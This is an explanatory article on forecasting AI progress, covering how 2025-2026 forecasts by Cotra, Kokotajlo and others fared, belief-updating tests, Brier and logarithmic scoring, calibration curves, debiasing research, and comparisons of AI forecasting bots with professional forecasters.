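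Several newspapers missed this distinction in January 2026 when they reported that the authors had postponed their date for AI's takeover. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that these reports compared an old most-likely year with a new median. The actual delay was smaller. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for AGI from 2028 to the end of 2030.

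### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. In a January 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been "somewhat too bullish" about benchmarks in 2025 and "much too bearish" about revenue, then made new forecasts for the end of 2026.

One forecast concerned the highest score on Epoch's overall benchmark index, which was then 154. Cotra's median forecast was 169 by the end of the year. In November, with seven weeks of the year left, Epoch reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, a rise of 20 points instead of the forecast 15. Cotra gave no range for this forecast, so it is hard to say how surprising the miss should be.

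Changes in how AI is measured can also account for part of the gap between a forecast and a later score. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the available data. It found that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the same scale and that testing methods changed over time. Epoch can also add new benchmarks to its index, so a five-point difference between a January forecast and a November score may not be exactly five points of progress.

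Cotra's forecast for programming looked too low within two months. The longest 50% time horizon in January was about five hours, and Cotra expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a March post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year. Both forecasts are hard to score because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks.

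Cotra also listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year, with about an 80% chance each, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance each. In August, an update on Planned Obsolescence (2026) went through them with help from two AI models:

- Of the easier tasks, AI had completed a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple visual novel. Planning a child's birthday party was unclear, and a coherent four-minute video seemed close.
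- Of the harder tasks, AI had perhaps managed to produce a publishable mathematics paper. Some people doubted that it could explain its proofs well enough. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but a simple count gives weaker support. Her probabilities implied five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they arrived evenly. There had been three or four, depending on whether the mathematics paper counted. She also warned that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to suit AI.

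The forecast of $110 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can't be checked until December's figures are available. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. If that does not happen, it would not by itself make the forecast a mistake, since events given a 10% chance should fail to happen about nine times in ten.

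### How long-range dates have moved

Nobody can yet grade AGI forecasts this way, but we can see how they have changed. A change does not show that the old forecast was unreasonable or that the new one is better.

Forecasts in the largest surveys of AI researchers changed sharply between 2022 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, which cut the expected wait from 38 years to 24. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

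These answers depend on how the question is worded. In the 2016 survey, one question asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. Another asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the median was 2138. Alexander notes that Grace treated these as two ways of asking the same thing. Sarma and colleagues write that even with a fixed definition, the framing of a question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

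That is about the size of the 13-year shift, but wording does not explain the shift, since it should not change the answer when two surveys ask the same question in the same way. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than either date, because a slightly different question could easily have produced a date in the 2030s or the 2060s instead of 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys many of the same people repeatedly. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. People answered on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to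 7.25.

The averages don't show how little most people changed their answers. After nine months of rapid AI progress, about three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% fell by more than a point, meaning they expected less from AI than before.

The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, uses a demanding definition, under which AI must beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, which could be later than its arrival. The date also assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. Combining the two figures gives about a 40% chance by 2050. Without that assumption, the median would be somewhere in the late 2050s. Experts were also very uncertain about the date,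 with a 25% chance by 2039 if it happens before 2100.

One of the panel's short-range forecasts was of the longest task that a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes people. When the survey opened on 20 April, that length was about 1.5 hours. Experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, superforecasters' was 3.5 and the public's was 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and almost reached the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

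The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. Their longer-term forecast, a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, is harder to defend. If the figure kept doubling every seven months from the May result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but their forecast assumes a large one. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037.

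### Testing for overreaction

Forecasts can also swing too much. Alexander describes how Metaculus users moved their date for a fairly easy version of AGI from 2055 to 2033 in response to the language model GPT-3. The date then drifted later for no obvious reason, and moved sharply earlier again in spring 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised the public but hardly changed the forecast.

Large swings are not necessarily irrational, because the news may have justified them. But there is a way to check for overreaction without deciding what each piece of news was worth. A rational forecaster's expected future belief equals their present one, so they cannot predict the direction of their next revision on average. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this into a test of how far beliefs move. They define

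movement = the sum of (new probability − old probability)²

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

where p is the current probability of an event. Uncertainty is highest at 50% and falls to zero when the answer is known. For a rational forecaster, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

To prove this, suppose a belief p becomes p′, which varies with the news but averages p. The average of (p′ − p)² is then the average of p′² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) minus the average of p′(1 − p′), which equals the same amount because p′ averages p.

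Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the rule with two fair coins. Before either lands, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin is heads, the belief moves to 50% and then to 0 or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. If it is tails, the belief drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

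Suppose someone's estimate that AGI will arrive by 2030 rises from 30% to 60% and falls back to 30%, twice. The movement is 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, but the uncertainty has not fallen. A rational forecaster who started at 30% would average a total movement of 0.21 by the time the answer was known. One such record could be bad luck, but a similar pattern across many questions would suggest that the person was overreacting.

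People who overreact to news, or forget what they knew before, change their forecasts too much. People who underreact change them too little, as do those with strong confirmation bias, who also become too certain. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others.

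*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If this holds for AI, people will change their forecasts too much after a rumour or clever demonstration, and too little after a result that should change their minds.

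The test needs repeated probabilities for one fixed event, but published AI timelines are usually median dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that dates alone cannot fail the test, because any series of expected values could be rational if the possible outcomes were spread widely enough. The last column of the table below roughly converts dates into probabilities by assuming that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived. The table uses Kokotajlo's medians for AGI from the AI Futures Project, and the change of about a year and a half that the project announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

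| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Implied chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 15% |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 22% |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 52% |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 56% |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 71% |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 81% |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 70% |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 57% |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 54% |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 50% |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | 64% |

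Kokotajlo's forecasts have already moved by about 0.18 in total, somewhat more than the 0.13 that a rational forecaster who started at 15% would average by the time the answer was known. He has also become less certain about this event, since 64% is closer to even odds than 15%. But this is only one record, and under the simplest version of the test, it would count as irrational only if the movement exceeded 2.6. Half of the movement comes from a single revision in 2020, when he also switched from forecasting human-level AI to forecasting a "point of no return". The series is not good evidence that Kokotajlo overreacted.

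Repeated revisions toward earlier dates can suggest that the original forecast was too late. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median for AGI from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031 in April 2025. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely, five in a row in the same direction would happen about one time in 16. Lifland says he began with a late date partly because he thought people who expected AI soon were more likely to go into AI safety. He may have discounted their views too heavily, but we can't know until AGI arrives.

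The run had ended by November 2025, when Lifland's median was back to 2035 after corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI was helping programmers less than expected. In April 2026 it moved about a year and a half earlier, after programming agents improved faster than the group had predicted. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in August.

When a reader asked whether another year of data should make such forecasts more certain, the AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that uncertainty could easily grow in any particular year, especially if AGI began to look further away.

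## Recording forecasts and measuring calibration

Epoch AI could grade the forecasts for 2025 because people had written down numbers and dates. Most people don't write down their own expectations about AI, so when the year ends they have only their memory to go on. A written record lets them check whether they are usually overconfident, and whether they tend to expect too much AI progress or too little.

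### Turning an expectation into a question

Nobody can grade the forecast "AI will get much better next year", because two people could look at the same year and disagree about whether it came true. A gradable forecast needs a threshold, a deadline and a source that will settle the answer. One example is "On 31 December 2027, will Epoch AI's benchmark index list a publicly available model that scores at least 16 points more than Claude Fable 5.2?"

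On the current scale, that means a score of at least 190. Measuring from a named model keeps the question usable if Epoch moves the whole scale up or down. The forecaster should also decide what happens if Epoch stops publishing the index. The simplest rule is to cancel the question. The forecaster should then write down a probability and a sentence explaining it.

The easiest question to grade may not be the most relevant one. An employer planning next year's hiring might care little about the index, since even its top models failed Epoch's staff standard. The employer could add a second question, such as whether Epoch will report, by the same date, that a model has met that standard on at least one task.

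A loosely worded forecast can be graded in more than one way, as happened with Ajeya Cotra's forecast about a publishable mathematics paper. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra considered that milestone beaten "in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, not of how well AI could explain it. A stricter grader could have marked it as not yet achieved.

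The choice of deadline also matters. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers publicly grade a year later. Of 69 predictions since 2018, they count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Many of the misses were right about the direction but too early. In 2023, for instance, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. They marked this as a miss a year later, but it came true after that.

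Giving probabilities for several deadlines, such as 20% by the end of 2027, 45% by 2028 and 70% by 2030, helps separate bad timing from a wrong idea. It also turns a timeline estimate into three questions that somebody can grade. The State of AI Report gives no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a 48% rate of full hits reflects good judgement about events its writers thought unlikely or poor judgement about events they thought nearly certain.

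### Scores that reward honesty

The usual grade for probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where N is the number of forecasts, p is each stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Squaring the difference makes honesty the best policy. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance. Someone who says 90% will score 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, so their expected score is

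0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

Saying 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and no other answer does better. In general, if the true chance is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second part, and the first part is zero only when p equals q. A rule that used the plain difference instead of its square would reward exaggeration. In the same example, an honest forecast of 70% would have an expected difference of 0.42, while claiming certainty would lower it to 0.30.

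The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It also rewards honesty, but penalizes misplaced certainty more. The table shows the expected scores when the true chance is 70%.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 |

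If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 90% has the same expected Brier score as a forecast of 50%, but a worse expected logarithmic score. Someone who says 100% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1 on that question and an infinite logarithmic score, so their average logarithmic score stays infinite however accurate their later forecasts are.

The Brier score is therefore more forgiving for a personal record. The logarithmic score is useful for comparing two people because the difference between their totals is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If one person's total is 3 points lower than another's on the same questions, the first person assigned about 20 times as much probability to the actual set of outcomes (e³ ≈ 20).

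### Calibration curves

Two forecasters can get the same score by making different mistakes. To identify their own mistakes, a forecaster can group their forecasts by stated probability, such as all those near 70%, and plot the share of each group that came true against that probability. On this plot, called a calibration curve, perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. If only 75% of the events someone called 90% likely happened, that point falls below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence.

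*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) plots these curves for volunteers who forecast world events between 2011 and 2013. The volunteers were slightly overconfident but well calibrated overall. They did worst when they claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100% came true only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth.

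A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, of which 50 happen. The first says 50% every time. The second says 90% for 50 events, of which 45 happen, and 10% for the other 50, of which 5 happen. The third sorts the events the same way but says 100% and 0%. Their scores split into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

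Calibration error is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave to each group of events and the rate at which those events happened. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's rate and the overall rate, so it measures how well someone distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones. Variability is the overall rate multiplied by one minus that rate, which is 0.25 here.

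| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Says 100% or 0% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without indicating which events to expect. An overconfident forecaster who separates likely events from unlikely ones can be far more useful. This ability is called resolution, and Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters owed their accuracy largely to being better at it.

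A calibration curve can also hide a consistent bias towards expecting fast or slow progress. Someone who underestimates AI will give too low a probability that a model will pass a test and too high a probability that it will fail. If their record mixes both kinds of question, the errors can cancel out in the curve. They can detect the bias by phrasing every question so that "yes" means faster progress. If their probabilities then average 40% but 55% of the events happened, they have been underestimating progress.

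### How many forecasts it takes

The result of one forecast shows almost nothing about a forecaster's skill. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams, which did better than most over the whole tournament, scored worse on this question than untrained individuals.

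A few dozen forecasts reveal miscalibration only if the error is large. If someone's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time in the long run, the chance that 14 or fewer out of 20 come true is only about 1%, so a result that low is good evidence of overconfidence. But someone whose 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time has just a 58% chance of a result that low, and someone whose forecasts come true 80% of the time has about a 20% chance. Even with 70 forecasts and a looser test, which wrongly flags a well-calibrated person about 4% of the time, the chance of detecting overconfidence in the person at 80% is only about three in four.

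AI questions teach less than these figures suggest because, as in the persuasion tournament, the answers tend to rise and fall together. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, 20 forecasts carry about as much information as four independent ones:

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 4.2

Forecasters can measure their general overconfidence better by adding questions on company revenue, regulation or subjects unrelated to AI. Only the AI questions can show whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate AI, so that bias takes longer to establish.

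### Overconfidence before the answers arrive

A group's forecasts can sometimes reveal overconfidence before any answers are known. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, on subjects from laundry robots to catastrophes. For quantities, he asked for a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

If people's 90% ranges are well calibrated, about nine in ten should contain the true answer, so most of the ranges must overlap. Carlini (2025) pointed out that on one question, about how AI would rank against people in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at least half of the respondents would be wrong whatever the result.

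One such question would not prove much, because well-calibrated people can all get the same question wrong. But Carlini saw overconfidence throughout the survey, both among people who expected AGI to put everyone out of work and among those who dismissed language models as a fad. Some respondents gave ranges for the programming contest that he thought existing models had probably already exceeded. He suggested they might have last tried a chatbot in early 2023.

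He also noticed that some answers were hard to reconcile. Many people expected no self-improving AI but thought AI laboratories would be worth tens of trillions of dollars. Anyone can check their own forecasts for this kind of tension without waiting until 2030.

His respondents were volunteers who faced no penalty for poor answers, so they may have given less thought to their ranges than people with money at stake. They could also have avoided being wrong on the programming question by answering "0 to 100%", which would have given Carlini no information. A fair score therefore has to penalise width as well as error. One standard rule for 90% ranges adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the correct answer falls outside it, so lower scores are better. If the correct answer is 99, a range of 60 to 80 scores 20 + 20 × 19 = 400, 0 to 100 scores 100, and 60 to 100 scores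 40.

### What training adds

Short lessons can improve forecasts a little. At the start of the 2011 tournament, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to about 45 minutes of training in probability. It taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias.

In the first year, trained people who worked alone averaged a Brier score of 0.18 in the middle weeks of a question, compared with 0.20 for untrained people. (Mellers and colleagues use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so their figures are twice as large.) Training improved both calibration and resolution, and the benefit lasted the eight to ten months of each year's contest. Over four years of these tournaments, the improvement in individuals' scores ranged from 6% to 12%.

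That is a good result for 45 minutes of training, but it would not turn a poor forecaster into an excellent one. In the second year, superforecasters scored about 0.10 in the middle weeks, compared with 0.18 for trained people working alone. The researchers had selected the superforecasters for their earlier accuracy and put them in teams, so training does not explain the difference. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts on each question, while members of ordinary teams averaged 1.6.

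The tournament's questions were about geopolitics and stayed open for about three months on average. Most of its volunteers had done some postgraduate study. The general lessons should help with AI, but how often something has happened before is a less useful guide when a technology is changing quickly.

### Questions that resolve too late

No one can grade a forecast of AGI in 2040 until it is too late to improve it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, found little work on how well people forecast more than five years ahead, and asked whether people who are well calibrated over short periods are also well calibrated over long ones. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, people's short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their long-range views.

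The tournament could only compare short-range accuracy with long-range beliefs, because nobody knows yet whose long-range beliefs are accurate. If the weaker forecasters' long-range errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth, there will be no correlation even if the best forecasters are right. Thirty-eight questions are also a noisy test of one person's skill, which would weaken any correlation. Still, the best short-range forecasters had no distinctive long-range view for others to adopt.

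A group's accurate one-year forecasts don't show that its long-range date is right. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the 2025 survey's accuracy on test scores "would naively indicate" that its median date of 2030 for human-level AI is on track. But participants with later dates predicted the scores about as well, so the same record supports those dates equally.

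Forecasters can get around the problem by predicting milestones that should come earlier if AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on such milestones and concrete triggers for rethinking a timeline, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030. They think AI has an 80% chance of completing such a project by the end of 2027 if AGI is coming by 2030, and a 40% chance if it is not. A success would have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise their estimate to about 57%, while a failure would have a ratio of 1/3 and lower it to about 18%.

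Writing these numbers down in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. They are still guesses, and the outcome will not show whether 80% and 40% were right. If a milestone is equally likely under both views, its outcome can help test someone's calibration but is not evidence for either view about AGI.

In August, AI was ahead of Cotra's predictions, but she did not automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes, partly because the tasks in her predictions had been easy to specify. That is a sensible reason, but it is easier to tell such reasons from excuses if a forecaster writes down in January how much a fast year should change their mind.

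A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, and the forecaster cancels it if the condition fails. Sarma and colleagues want more of these forecasts because a government that knows an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether its own choices would change that chance. But a conditional forecast may not measure the effect of a choice. Someone might think AGI by 2035 is much less likely if investment in AI halves, mainly because such a drop would suggest that AI had disappointed investors. That forecast could be correct even if a law that halved investment would delay AGI by only a year.

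Conditional forecasts are more useful for finding contradictions, which needs no waiting. Suppose someone says there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2030. They also give a 30% chance that AI will complete the long software project by the end of 2027, with a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 if it does and 5% if it does not. Those answers imply

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215

or about 22%, so at least one of the four numbers must change.

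None of these replies makes a one-year record a reliable guide to the date of AGI. A bad record is probably more informative than a good one. If someone's 90% ranges for next year contain the answer only half the time, there is little reason to trust their narrow range for something much further away. A good record removes that reason for doubt but doesn't establish when AGI will arrive.

### AI forecasters as a check

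AI systems now forecast short-range events about as well as the best people. Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots, and hides the professionals' answers so the bots cannot copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score against the professionals in each season, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

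| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The scores are logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question, −20 means that the bots gave the correct answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.3 means about 0.3% less. The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from luck. The best individual forecasters are still human. When everyone competed separately, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

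Claims about how bots compare with professional forecasters go out of date quickly. In July 2026, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reported that Metaculus's professionals led the bots in every contest "by a large margin". That was no longer true by early September, when Wilson (2026) published the spring results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

Good Judgment was disputing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reports that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. That comparison still relied on the 2024 human baseline. Metaculus's results are stronger evidence because the AI systems and the human forecasters answered the same questions at the same time.

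A bot that ties with professional forecasters would probably beat most readers. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that language models had overtaken the median member of the public on ForecastBench by October 2025. But the top ten bots, unlike an ordinary chatbot, often combine several models with extensive news searches. Metaculus also entered dozens of models in the spring contest, all with the same simple prompt. Only one reached the top 20 of 173 bots, and none reached the top ten.

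An AI's forecast also has to be independent to be a useful second opinion. ForecastBench shows its entrants the current prediction market price, which is itself a crowd's forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than they would have done by repeating a market price, and none clearly did better. The benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and copying the price would have scored 70.9. Someone who reads a market's forecast and then asks a chatbot that has found the same market may be counting one opinion twice.

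AI forecasters have other weaknesses. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that they can do a week of human research in half an hour but sometimes misapply probability or rely too heavily on their own reasoning. Metaculus's simple prompt also includes an instruction to give extra weight to the status quo. That is good advice for most world events, but it could make a model underestimate AI progress, as it would have on the AI tests in the persuasion tournament.

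A person who uses an AI to check a forecast should write down their own probability first, so that the AI's number cannot anchor it. They should then ask the AI the exact question in a fresh conversation, without revealing their answer, and request its reasons and sources. If the two estimates differ widely, it is worth looking for a fact that one of them doesn't account for.

If the disagreement remains, averaging the two forecasts is a reasonable default. If the person's forecast is 80%, the AI's is 40%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. The averaged forecast of 60% scores 0.16, which is better because lower scores are better. The averaged forecast always scores better than the average of the two scores, by the square of half the difference between the forecasts. It does not always score better than the better forecaster, so it helps to record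 both forecasts and check after a few dozen questions whether one forecaster deserves more weight. No such record exists for the date of AGI, because the questions in these contests resolve within months.

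## Weighing a new claim about AI

Anyone who keeps written forecasts has to decide how much to change them when news arrives. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported that the new model Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects. When the test came out in October 2025, the best score was 2.5%.

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 self-contained projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and game development. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and The Decoder reports that human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good, so a near miss counts the same as a useless file. A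 score of 41.3% does not mean AI can do 41% of jobs, since most jobs involve more than self-contained projects.

United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* used the first result to argue against hype, stressing that AI agents had failed at 97% of the work. The figure was accurate, but a single score doesn't show how fast AI is improving. A reader who concluded that AI would remain bad at freelance work for years would have been wrong within thirteen months.

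### Considering the opposite

One way to judge a claim fairly is to imagine that it had turned out the other way. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that several biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 participants, one revisiting the death penalty studies of 1979 and the other on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

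In the death penalty experiment, the researchers told some people to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The first instruction reduced bias more than the second, probably because most people already think they are being fair.

A sceptic might object that the Remote Labor Index leaves out meetings, office politics and unclear instructions. The objection is a good one, but the sceptic could ask whether they also raised it when the best score was 2.5%. An enthusiast pleased with 41.3% could likewise ask whether they would have called the test bad if the score had been 5%.

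The instruction mainly corrects how people rate evidence. Guess and Coppock found that people can rate unwelcome evidence harshly and still shift their views towards its conclusion, so fairer ratings may improve beliefs less than one would hope.

Another version of the method is to list reasons why a number might be wrong. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against a suggested value were less influenced by it. Later results have been weaker. In a 2024 experiment, *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, some people rated a supplier after seeing a flattering anchor. Those who considered the opposite put the chance of using the supplier again at 68%, compared with 74% for those who did not. The difference was about 0.3 standard deviations, and some of their other ratings hardly differed. Even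 the differences that the researchers called significant would have narrowly missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

Reviews are more encouraging, but their standard for success is generous. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* covers 87 studies of ways to reduce bias, including considering the opposite, and counts 60 of the methods tested as at least partly successful. Journals may also be less likely to publish studies in which a method failed.

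Listing counterarguments can also make a sound estimate worse. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* gives two possible reasons why the method works. People may choose a midpoint between two answers, or they may feel less certain and move toward the middle. Either could weaken a sound estimate as well as an inflated one. It is safer to look for specific facts that would change the estimate, and to keep the estimate if none turn up. The question from the 1984 experiment carries less of this risk because it concerns the quality of the evidence rather than the conclusion.

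### Training people to avoid bias

Researchers have also tried to reduce people's bias in general, so they would not need a special instruction each time. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested a detective game in which players search for a missing neighbour. After each level, the game explained confirmation bias and two other biases, showed players how biased their choices had been, and gave them practice problems. The researchers randomly assigned 243 people to play it for about an hour or watch a 30-minute video about the same biases.

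Confirmation bias fell by 1.09 standard deviations among people who played the game, and was still down by 0.58 eight weeks later. Among those who watched the video, it fell by 0.38 and was still down by 0.26. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests more than once. But participants were assigned at random, so the results do show that the game worked better than the video.

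Right after training, people who had watched the video recognised examples of each bias better than the players did, scoring 69 out of 100 compared with 59, but their own answers were more biased. Someone who has only read about confirmation bias may still be prone to it.

A harder test is whether training helps when nobody mentions bias. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave the same game to business students in Paris. In a separate class, the students decided whether a motor racing team should race on a cold day. The payoffs favoured racing, but anyone who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail. Of the 108 students who had not yet trained, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had.

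The article's text calls this a 29% reduction. The percentages imply 19%, which is the figure in the journal's abstract.

The students had chosen their own training sessions, so the comparison was not random, and those who trained first also did better on a short reasoning test. But Sellier and colleagues found that the difference remained after they adjusted for this, and it was larger among the 94 students who trained within three days of the class. Most of the trained students still got the case wrong. A single case also cannot fully separate better reasoning from greater caution, because the cautious choice was the right one. The researchers checked that lower confidence did not explain the result, but a person can be confident and still dislike risk.

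Professionals seem to benefit from training too, at least briefly. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave 40 minutes of training to 116 students and 56 analysts who assess threats to a European country. Both groups became less biased, but the researchers tested them straight afterwards and had no untrained group for comparison. Even after training, the analysts gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. On average, both groups thought they were less biased than other people, and people's views of their own bias did not correlate with their actual bias.

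Two reviews are less encouraging. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only twelve suitable studies that followed people for at least two weeks, and only one tested whether training carried over to a realistic decision. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that training substantially helps people in real life. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, combined 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. They write in *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* that training works and games beat lectures, but "confirmation bias won't budge".

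That conflicts with the large effects of the detective game. Those effects may have looked bigger than they were because the study had no untrained group, or the game may be better than most courses. The most relevant evidence for forecasters is still the geopolitical tournament, in which a short lesson in probability made forecasts slightly more accurate. Because these benefits are modest or uncertain, following a procedure for each new claim is safer than relying on having trained once.

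### Extending a trend

A new result is easier to judge when compared with what a simple trend would have predicted. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend. But different ways of extending a trend can give very different predictions.

About eight months after the Remote Labor Index appeared, the Center for AI Safety reported a new best score of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. A reader could have used only that score and the original 2.5% to forecast the best score five months later.

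| Assumption | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No further change | 15.8% |
| The same number of points each month | 24% |
| The same growth in the odds each month | 39% |
| The same percentage growth each month | 50% |
| Actual best score | 41.3% |

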